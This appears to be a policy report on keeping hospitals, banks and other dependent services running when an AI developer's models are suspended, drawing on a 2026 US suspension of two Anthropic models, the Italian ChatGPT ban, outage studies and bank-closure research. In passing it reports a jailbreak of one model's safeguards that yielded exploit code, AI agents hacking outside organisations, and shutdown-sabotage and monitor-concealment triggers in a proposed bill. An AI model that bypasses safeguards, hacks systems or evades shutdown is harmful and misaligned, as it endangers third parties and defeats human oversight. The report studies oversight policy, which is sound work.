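# Keeping dependent services running when an AI developer's models are suspended

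## What it means to suspend a model that others depend on

Many businesses and public bodies rely on AI models that they do not own. The developer, the company that trains a model and controls access to it, sells that access to other firms, which build the model into software for hospitals, banks and government offices. A downstream service is a product, business process or public service that needs someone else's model to work. A suspension is an order that takes a model out of service for a time, or a developer's decision to comply with such an order. Downstream services can then stop too, although their owners have broken no rule and may not know which model they use.

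Such a suspension happened in June 2026, when a US government directive led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models from every customer. AI law, published proposals and other industries' methods for handling failure offer parts of a solution, but nobody appears to have published a complete scheme for keeping dependent services running.

### One request, from the ward to the model

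A hospital might use an application to draft discharge letters. When a doctor presses a button, the application sends the patient's notes to the software vendor that wrote it. The vendor's server adds formatting instructions and forwards the request to a cloud company that resells access to several developers' models. The cloud company checks the vendor's account, records the charge and routes the request to machines that hold the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Those machines run the model on the request to produce the letter, a step called inference. The letter then returns along the same path. A bank that screens payments has much the same chain, except that its program may also act on the answer, for instance by holding a transfer.

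The effect of a suspension order depends on who receives it. An order to the hospital stops use at that hospital only, while an order to the vendor stops one product at every hospital that bought it. If the order binds only the cloud company, a vendor that also has an account directly with the developer can keep using the same model. An order to the developer ends all access, unless the developer has released the model's weights for download. In that case, anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, and the developer can't turn those copies off.

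In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez examines the same problem for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions as well as write text. Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent, but none of them is enough to stop it completely.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | Instructions already issued, which other systems may still carry out |
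| Connections to tools and other systems | Downstream service | The program, which may retry or find another route |
| The server that runs the program | Downstream service or cloud company | The model, for everyone else who calls it |
| The servers that run the model | Developer | The program, with its requests to other systems already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Processors already in use, since export controls govern their acquisition |
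| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Every outside effect, and possibly corrupted logs |

An abrupt halt is a nuisance for the discharge letters, because the doctor has to type them. It can be worse for the bank, because an agent that stops halfway through a batch leaves some payments held, some released and some in an unknown state. The customer can also do little to help itself. Perez compares hospitals and banks with airlines, which do not build their aircraft but do keep their own maintenance engineers and flight data. A hospital cannot inspect the model it uses, so it cannot independently judge whether the fault behind a suspension order affects its letters.

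### Four events that take a model away

An error on a doctor's screen looks the same whether the cause is the withdrawal of one model, the withdrawal of all the developer's models, seizure or insolvency. These events differ in what is still running afterwards. The distinctions are based on how developers serve models, not on any statute.

When a government orders one model withdrawn, the developer's older models normally keep running. The vendor can switch its software to one of them, ideally one it has already tested on discharge letters. The June 2026 directive was similar, though it named two models.

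An order may instead cover every model the developer serves, perhaps because officials have lost confidence in the company's security rather than in a particular model. The vendor then can't fall back on an older model from the same developer, so it needs one from another developer or one whose weights it holds itself.

Seizure means that a public authority takes control of the weights or of the systems that run them. Because weights are a file, officials can take a copy and leave the developer's machines alone, in which case users notice nothing. If officials take over the machines, old and new models both stop unless the authority has the staff and contracts to keep them running.

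An insolvent developer's models, old and new, can all keep running as long as somebody pays for the computing power, because insolvency involves no order against any of them. When the money runs out, they all stop unless a buyer, an administrator or the state pays.

These differences affect how much protection users can safely have. There is no safety reason to stop a hospital from using a model for another six months after its developer becomes insolvent, but if the model was suspended because it is dangerous, continued use may be what the order is meant to prevent.

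### Who can order a stop today

The clearest existing power over a model is in Article 93(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, which allows the European Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, Perez points out that a provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power took effect on 2 August 2026.

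Withdrawing a model is the last step in a long escalation. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes technical dialogue with developers as its first choice. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising models, can then demand documents and evaluate the model. It may also open a structured dialogue in which the developer offers to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, likens this to how companies settle EU competition cases and warns that the office has too few staff for its mandate.

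The Commission has begun to use its milder powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told journalists that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

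Article 93 makes no provision for users. The three short paragraphs on the European Commission's *Article 93* page don't mention downstream services, a notice period or a fallback model (an older, weaker or different model that takes over requests when the usual one is unavailable). An official could consider disruption when judging what is "necessary and appropriate", but the article doesn't require it.

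The AI Act also lets national authorities order the withdrawal or recall of a particular high-risk system, such as one vendor's triage product, and requires a hospital to suspend its own use of such a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. These rules apply to systems, not to the underlying model. They may also be delayed, as Christoph reported in May 2026 that amendments then under negotiation would postpone the high-risk obligations until as late as December 2027.

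The United States has no equivalent statute. President Trump's Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, sets up a voluntary framework for early government access to new models and names no official who may halt one. The June directive came from the Commerce Department as an export control. It barred foreign nationals from the two models, and because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it shut out everyone. According to Perez, as of October the government had not published the directive or stated its legal basis. Export control is poorly suited to halting a model because it regulates which foreigners may receive a technology, so officials have no obvious reason to ask which American hospitals run on it. At the state level, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither lets anyone interrupt a model.

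Several Asian governments have broader powers on paper. In South Korea, the head of any central administrative agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Vietnamese agencies can demand that a system be temporarily suspended after a serious incident. Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct violations. China's 2026 rules for human-like chatbots also give users a small protection by requiring providers to notify them before a service ends.

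### The AI Kill Switch Act and its Californian predecessor

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the United States a dedicated power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they complained that the Commerce Department had had to "awkwardly use an export law" the month before. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

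The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It binds companies that offer such a system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The definition includes firms that operate "a system that incorporates such technology", so a large cloud reseller could qualify as well as the developer. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Older models that cost less than the threshold would fall outside the definition, so a developer could still have those to offer customers even after a broad order.

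The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. That means one of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

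Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the Secretary considered the request. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and failure to respond would count as refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

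The sponsors present the bill as a response to the June suspension and to a July breach in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but it might not have applied to either. Broadband Breakfast observed that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. In June, the government pointed to a way around the models' safeguards, and such a weakness does not by itself meet any of the definitions above.

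Under the House bill, a company that receives an emergency order must notify operators and users, "to the extent practicable", of the order and how it might affect them. When the Secretary writes the general rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as measures that include moving a dependent operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. These requirements apply only to the rule-making stage. The emergency order itself need only be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, a standard that does not mention effects on third parties. Only the company can appeal, so a hospital that depends on the model would have no say in the order and might learn of it after its software had stopped working. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026)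 concluded that a sudden order threatens a business's continuity unless the business has a second system ready to switch to another model.

California's legislature had already addressed the infrastructure problem in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training, of the model and of every derivative under their control. A developer carrying out a shutdown would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Perez counts the Kill Switch Act as the only other proposal to weigh the harm a shutdown could cause. Unlike that Act, SB 1047 left the judgement to the developer, who has a commercial interest in finding that a shutdown would be too disruptive.

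### What forty instruments leave out

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, international codes, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only three of the seven apply to a system in operation, and Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act is the only binding provision that applies to the underlying general-purpose model. The survey covers only instruments whose main task is to govern AI, so it excludes export-control law, which was the legal basis for the June suspension. Perez says the list is probably incomplete, but it would take many omissions to change the finding that binding stop requirements are rare.

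The binding provisions share some gaps that would affect the hospital. None provides for halting a system at several sites at once. The EU AI Act sets the order in which companies must inform one another of a problem, but not the order in which they must act, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The vendor and the cloud company could each wait for the other to act while the hospital waits for both. On preservation, the AI Act calls for a halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define that state. China's 2026 rules do require some providers to store the relevant records, and the Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve model weights and telemetry, the technical record of how the system behaved.

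The lack of rules for resuming service probably hurts users most. No instrument in force specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence, and the Kill Switch Act sets neither a time limit nor conditions for lifting an order. Without a date or stated conditions, a hospital has to guess how long it will be without its model. If the model will be back within days, doctors can type letters until then, but if the wait will be six months, the hospital should move to another supplier at once, with the testing and retraining that involves.

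Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities owe the people they serve a defined minimum of service during an AI interruption, and finds no such duty in existing continuity law or in the AI instruments. Such a duty would help, but governments would still have to work out how to protect users when a model is suspended without making its developer too important to stop. Notice periods, exemptions and time to switch models all make a suspension slower or less complete. If officials must first be sure that no important service will fail, a developer becomes harder to suspend with every hospital it signs up. But if they make no provision for users, they may hesitate to order a suspension even when the danger is real, because they know it will hurt patients and bank customers. Bank regulators faced a similar problem with banks too large to close, and built procedures for closing them while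 payments continue.

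## What past suspensions did to users

Whether AI needs procedures like those for failing banks depends partly on how badly users fare without them. The June 2026 suspension cut off every customer of two leading models without warning, but it is weak evidence because almost nobody had had time to depend on the models. Some of the better evidence comes from a chatbot ban in 2023 and from ordinary outages.

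### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

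Researchers at Amazon, which resells Anthropic's models through its cloud business, soon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary with his concerns on Thursday 11 June.

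Accounts conflict on how much warning Anthropic then received. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. ET call that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect immediately. By either account, Anthropic had only hours. Its customers had no notice, because the statement that told them of the order also announced that Anthropic was disabling the models.

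The directive applied only to foreign nationals, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A request like the hospital's reaches the developer through a vendor and a cloud company, and it may not identify the doctor who made it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned that the restriction could also cover indirect use, such as an internal tool that forwards a foreign employee's request to the model. An American hospital with one foreign doctor would therefore have had its own compliance problem.

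Mythos 5 came back first. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, the government approved access for a set of US organisations on 26 June, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic of "significant progress" in their talks. These organisations came first presumably because a short list of known users is much easier to vet than the general public. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts the suspension at 19 days, which fits these dates better than the two weeks in the headline *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

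### The government's grounds and Anthropic's objections

The letter to Anthropic cited national security without giving details, so the government's reasons are known mainly through officials and the press. Besides the Amazon finding, Nolan (2026) reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access to the model. Officials also told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive to patch Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that the chief executive had declined (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026).

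Anthropic's main objection was that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that many weaker ones could also identify them. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the single vulnerability. The company argued that if a finding this narrow justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

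Other evidence also pointed to weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. On the day of release, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute reported that his team had extracted malicious answers from the model within a few hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether this influenced the order. Some commentators also thought that Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself by describing the earlier Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. Anthropic, however, reports that testers from the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

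The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Customers had to wait until Anthropic had built it and satisfied the government. On 12 June, Anthropic could promise only to restore access "as soon as possible".

### What customers lost

The most specific complaints came from security teams. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said many companies with access were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. On Sunday 14 June more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift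 the ban because it had taken the best models away from defenders. These complaints were about lost time and opportunity, and none of the companies in the Bloomberg report described a product that had stopped working.

The evidence about hospitals is thinner. Alistair Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, wrote that British hospitals "were piloting" the model when a foreign government switched it off (CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*). Hospitals run pilots before they let patient care depend on a tool, so his account doesn't show that care was disrupted. According to SiliconANGLE, another MP, Tom Tugendhat, said that dozens of hospitals and companies lost access in the middle of vital research. Neither report names a hospital.

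Software that called Fable 5 directly was more exposed. Greenberg Traurig expected interruptions at companies that had already built the model in, and singled out systems that adopt the newest model automatically. These systems request a model by an alias, a label that always points to the latest version, instead of by its exact name. A vendor using an alias could have moved to Fable 5 on the Tuesday without anyone deciding to, and lost its service on the Friday. The firm advised customers to search their software for these aliases and to check whether a reseller was still sending requests to the suspended models.

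The service that customers got back differed somewhat from the one they had lost. The new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some users complained that it also censored basic biology questions. Subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and McCann warned that the model would not work at all on standard enterprise accounts unless they had paid for extra credits. A vendor that had tested its product on Fable 5 in the first three days would have been wise to test it again.

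McCann also overstated the disruption by describing European and Asian businesses as locked out of their AI infrastructure for the whole period. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models ran throughout. A business that had switched to Fable 5 on Tuesday could go back to the model it had used on Monday, although Greenberg Traurig cautioned that contracts, validation procedures or sector rules might require a review first. Three days is also too short for a hospital or a bank to buy a model, test it and build a service around it.

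Security teams had more to lose than other users and no equivalent model to fall back on, which may be why they complained the loudest. Some had worked with Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos 5, since April, and Anthropic says no other model matches Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

### The orders to federal agencies

In February 2026 the US government had used a different method against Anthropic, when President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed it to use AI models "for any lawful purpose", and Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which required the armed forces to stop using its models and barred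 defence contractors from using them on government contracts. Anthropic was still challenging the designation in federal court in June.

These orders applied to users, not to the developer, so every other customer kept its service. For the agencies, they were broader than the June directive because they also ruled out Anthropic's older models. Contractors could still use Claude for private clients but had to keep it out of government work, so they needed to know which tools and staff were involved in each contract.

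The dispute was over contract terms, and nobody claimed that the models had suddenly become dangerous to run. So the government could let an agency keep using Claude while it moved to a replacement, with little or no added safety risk. Kahn does not name any federal service that broke or any model that replaced Claude, so his account is more useful for understanding how such an order works than how it affected users.

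### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI had responded to those concerns. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the unexpected ban, the first natural experiment on losing a language model, to study what programmers did without ChatGPT.

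They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days from 3 to 6 April with the same weekdays a week earlier, ending on 6 April because the next day was Good Friday. Their estimate, a difference in differences, is the change in Italian activity minus the change in the other three countries over the same days. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries alike, such as the approach of Easter.

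Overall, the ban had no detectable effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output, but it did reduce routine maintenance. On an average day about 1.4% of users closed an "issue" (a reported bug or a request), and the ban cut that share by almost half a percentage point, or roughly a third. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce some output in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes, but the gain then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that novices had been losing time to wrong answers they could not recognise, but can't rule out that ChatGPT was simply a distraction.

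A suspension today could still harm programmers. At the time of the Italian suspension, ChatGPT was four months old and often wrong about code. GitHub Copilot, which many programmers preferred, stayed available in Italy, as did the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped within days, so some Italians probably never lost ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later paper on language models in software development, also notes that the study covered only a short period.

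Financial analysts fared worse under the same ban. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) compares Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and forecast accuracy fell. The effect was larger among analysts whose earlier reports appeared to be written with AI help, which makes it more likely that the loss of ChatGPT was the cause. Investors were affected too, since the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened. Analysts may have fared worse because they had no equivalent of Copilot, or because ChatGPT was already good at summarising company documents in 2023.

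### What outages show

Outages give researchers many more cases to study than suspensions do, and users can't predict them. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange ran about 6% below average during eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023, according to a summary by Singapore Management University. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found nearly the same drop, 5.6%, in private investors' trading volume, using five-minute intervals. The exchange itself kept working, so a fall of that size shows that some people consult a chatbot before they trade and hold back when it is down.

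The most detailed evidence comes from Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, who compiled a register of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and computing providers since January 2025. Wu matched AI outages with the activity of automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Their programs look for quick profits, such as from small price differences between exchanges. Ethereum records both the release of a new trading program and every trade a running program makes, so Wu could distinguish building software from using it.

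The main estimate covers 8,997 addresses, the accounts from which people trade or release programs, over 650 days. Leaving out adjustments for the weekday and month, Wu's model of the number of addresses that release a new trading program on day t is:

expected number = exp(α + β₀H₀ + β₁H₁ + β₂H₂ + β₃H₃)

Here H₀ is the number of hours of outage at Anthropic or OpenAI on that day, H₁ the hours on the day before, and so on. Each β measures how strongly an hour of outage affects releases after that many days. For an eight-hour outage, exp(8β) gives releases as a fraction of their usual rate:

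| Days after an eight-hour outage | Releases relative to usual | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Releases fell by a third on the day of the outage and again two days later. Wu's explanation is that an outage immediately delays programs in final testing, but delays programs at an earlier stage only when their own release date arrives. Releases may have rebounded on the third day, but the interval for that estimate includes no change. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, so the traders had not made up all the lost work by then. The traders' non-trading programs showed no clear drop, which suggests that a general network fault was not to blame.

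Trading programs already in operation mostly kept running. Trades that exploit price differences continued at 99% of their usual rate during outages. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral fell sharply, but the drop did not closely match the timing of the outages, and Wu does not explain it. The general result makes sense because the traders use AI to write their software, not to run it. These programs decide in milliseconds, while a request to a language model takes seconds.

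If a bank's programmers use a model to write payment software, an outage delays the next version but payments continue. If the software itself sends each transfer to the model for screening, Wu's results give no reason to think payments would continue. The hospital's discharge-letter program also depends on the model while it runs.

People have some resilience that software lacks. Wu cites earlier research in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a study that asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days. The participants postponed some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower standards in their writing. An English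 teacher worked overtime because finding materials took so much longer. Some also said they understood their work better when they had to reason it through themselves. The sample is tiny, and six of the ten were students. All had volunteered, and one said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due that week.

Her reluctance is apparently common among professionals. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered it in a study of how much AI speeds up programmers, which requires participants to do some tasks without AI. Significantly more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so dependence may not explain every refusal. But if the most dependent people stay away, studies of volunteers will tend to understate the harm a suspension would do.

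### Notice, alternatives and the age of the model

Users had no useful notice of the June suspension, the Italian ban or the outages, so we can only infer how much it would have helped. Notice probably matters little to a programmer, who can delay a release for a few days. It matters more where a model is part of a live process. With a few hours' notice, a bank could finish a batch of payments and switch its screening to staff. In June, a few days' notice might also have let some organisations show that only Americans would use the models, so that Anthropic would not have had to cut off their access. But notice also gives attackers the same extra time.

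Alternatives can soften a suspension. Opus 4.8 did so in June, and Copilot probably did for Italian programmers. But alternatives can fail at the same time. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok once had overlapping outages that lasted more than an hour. Of the model outages with a stated cause in Wu's register, 27% came from a fault at an underlying cloud company and another 19% from too much demand. A suspension could lead to more outages from excess demand, because it would send one developer's customers to its rivals all at once.

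The harm from a suspension may depend most on how long the model has been available, but this effect is the hardest to measure. Fable 5 had been public for three days and ChatGPT for four months when governments stopped them, so few organisations can have rebuilt their work around either. The recent outages hit tools that people had used for years, but they were short. The 709 in Wu's register that lasted between an hour and a day averaged under four hours, and the June suspension lasted more than a hundred times that. None of these studies covers the case that would worry an official most, the loss for weeks of a model that hospitals and banks have relied on for a year or more, so anyone deciding on such an order would have to guess at the damage.

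## How dependence makes supervisors hesitate

An official deciding whether to suspend a model must weigh the damage from a suspension against the harm the model may do if it keeps running, and may have to guess at both. A short formula makes the comparison clearer and helps explain why even a conscientious official might leave a dangerous model in service. The formula is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. No AI law contains it, although an American law on drug shortages comes close.

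### A threshold for suspending a model

Let p be the probability that the model will cause serious harm if it stays in service. H is the harm that a suspension would avert, and D is the disruption it would cause to users and the people they serve. Leaving the model running has an expected cost of p × H. Suspending it costs D whether or not the model was dangerous. The official should therefore suspend when

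p × H > D

or, put another way, when p is above the threshold

p* = D / H

Suppose the serious harm a model might do amounts to a loss of 100 (H), and the disruption from suspending it amounts to a loss of 8 (D), in the same units. The threshold for suspension is then an 8% chance of serious harm. An official who puts the chance at 5% should leave the model running, because the expected harm of 5 is smaller than the certain disruption of 8. Now suppose that hospitals and banks have tested a fallback model and trained staff to take over urgent work, so that a suspension would cause a loss of only 1. The threshold falls to 1%, and the same official, with the same evidence, should suspend the model. These numbers are illustrative, and real estimates of H for the worst cases are little better than guesses.

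Bank supervisors face a similar choice when they decide how weak a bank must be before they intervene. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes a trade-off between acting against a healthy bank and failing to act against a weak one. The right trigger depends on how large a loss each error causes. For an AI model, a needless suspension causes a loss of D, while failing to suspend a dangerous model adds a loss of H − D, since a timely suspension would have caused a loss of D anyway. Weighting each error by its probability gives the condition for suspending, (1 − p) × D < p × (H − D), which simplifies to the same threshold.

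Among other omissions, the formula treats the decision as a single choice, when an official can also wait a week for better evidence. Whether waiting is wise depends on how much the evidence is likely to settle and on whether the harm might come first, since officials can lift a suspension but can't undo a cyberattack.

No one knows D in advance either, partly because it grows with the length of the suspension. If the official thinks D is between 2 and 20, the threshold is between 2% and 20%. Using the average would be reasonable, but an official who expects to be blamed for a bad outcome may plan for 20.

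H depends on how well a suspension works. If attackers already have a copy of the weights, stopping the developer's service might prevent only half the harm, which would double the threshold from 8% to 16%. Measures short of a full stop, such as cutting off the riskiest accounts, each have their own H and D.

### Good and bad reasons to wait

An official who waits for 8% because a suspension really would cost 8 is doing the job properly. Waiting can also be right in banking. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* warns that a "triggerhappy" approach to closing weak banks could cause a collapse that patience would have avoided. The paper accepts that forbearance, a supervisor's choice to act late or not at all against a firm that meets the conditions for action, can sometimes bring net benefits where regulation is sophisticated. But it recommends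 less discretion in developing countries, where supervisors tend to have worse information and weaker incentives to serve the public.

The threshold can also rise for worse reasons. D increases with every hospital that builds on a developer's models, and with anything that makes it hard to leave, such as an interface that no rival supports. If D rises from 8 to 20, the official must be 20% sure before acting. Much of the increase may be legitimate and reflect how useful the models are, but it also gives the developer some protection from suspension. The developer then has less reason to help customers prepare for a suspension or to spend money on preventing one. This is a form of moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear the consequences.

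The official's own incentives can have the same effect. A suspension leads to cancelled appointments and frozen payments within hours, and everyone knows who signed the order. The danger from a model left running is invisible and may not cause harm until the official has changed jobs, if ever. An official who gives D its full weight but H only a quarter of its weight will act as if H were 25, and wait until p reaches 32% before suspending the model.

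Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) similarly describe bank supervisors as weighing the reputational, political and fiscal damage from acting early against the damage from a wider crisis later. Earlier studies they cite suggest that some supervisors delay to hide poor skills or bad past decisions, and others because they fear that acting will start a panic. Justified and unjustified delay look the same from outside, so to tell them apart, researchers have to check whether supervisors delay more when action would do more damage to the public, or whether the delay depends on something else, such as the date of the next election.

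### Banks that stayed open

Governments have closed enough banks to allow such a check. *Too Many to Fail?* (Brown and Dinç, 2011) follows the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging-market countries from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks, and other institutions bought 32. The study estimates a hazard rate, the rate at which governments step in among banks that have survived so far. It models purchases alongside government action because, once another institution has bought a weak bank, nobody can observe whether the government would have closed it.

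A failing bank was more likely to stay open if the country's other banks were weak too. The hazard rate was about 15 to 40% higher when those other banks were at the 75th percentile of health than when they were at the 25th. A bad economy can't easily explain this, because it should produce more failures when other banks are weak, and Brown and Dinç found fewer. The banks that governments eventually took over had been losing an average of 1.9% of their assets a year, which suggests that many had made losses for several years before anyone stepped in.

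There could be a good reason for such delay, since closing one bank may cause others that have lent to it to fail. But Brown and Dinç found that the amount a bank had borrowed from other banks did not explain the pattern. This test is weak, because it uses annual accounts and many of these loans last only overnight. The risk of revealing bad news, tested by checking whether a bank already had a public credit rating, did not explain the pattern either. The effect was stronger in countries with larger government deficits, and governments were less likely to act in the second half of the electoral cycle. Both findings are consistent with officials wanting to postpone a visible cost.

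In 34 of the 40 cases the government kept the bank running, so customers may not have had much to fear from a takeover. The study is therefore better evidence that officials postpone expense and bad publicity than that they fear interrupting services. It also covers only takeovers and closures, so a government that seemed to be doing nothing may have been lending to the bank or buying its bad loans.

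US bank regulators have been similarly reluctant. *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks* (Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw, 2015) uses regulators' decisions to estimate the costs they perceived in closing banks. It finds that they delayed closures partly to defer costs and partly because they disliked closing certain banks, particularly the very large and the very small.

Firms may also learn from this behaviour. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model in *Too many to fail*, healthy banks can buy a failed one when failures are few. When many banks fail together, there are too few buyers, and the regulator does best to rescue some or all of them. The regulator might do better by promising in advance never to rescue banks, but the promise isn't credible because breaking it will be the better choice in a crisis. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent. Banks can foresee the rescue, so they gain by taking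 the same risks as their rivals. Small banks gain most because a regulator could easily let one fail on its own.

If the model holds for AI, a weakness shared by several developers could protect all of them from suspension. This is an inference, but the June 2026 dispute offers some support for it. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the demonstration in Amazon's report. If that demonstration alone justified a suspension, consistency would have required suspending other developers' models too, leaving customers with fewer alternatives.

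Critics blamed regulators for acting too late in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, and Congress tried to reduce regulators' discretion with a 1991 law. The law introduced prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories by capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. As a bank drops through the categories, regulators must take increasingly severe measures, ending in closure.

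The 2008 financial crisis was the first serious test of the early-action rule. According to GAO, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010, and 270 of them failed. All 270 failures cost the deposit insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. The median loss was 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without going through the early-action process, so the rule appears to have saved little.

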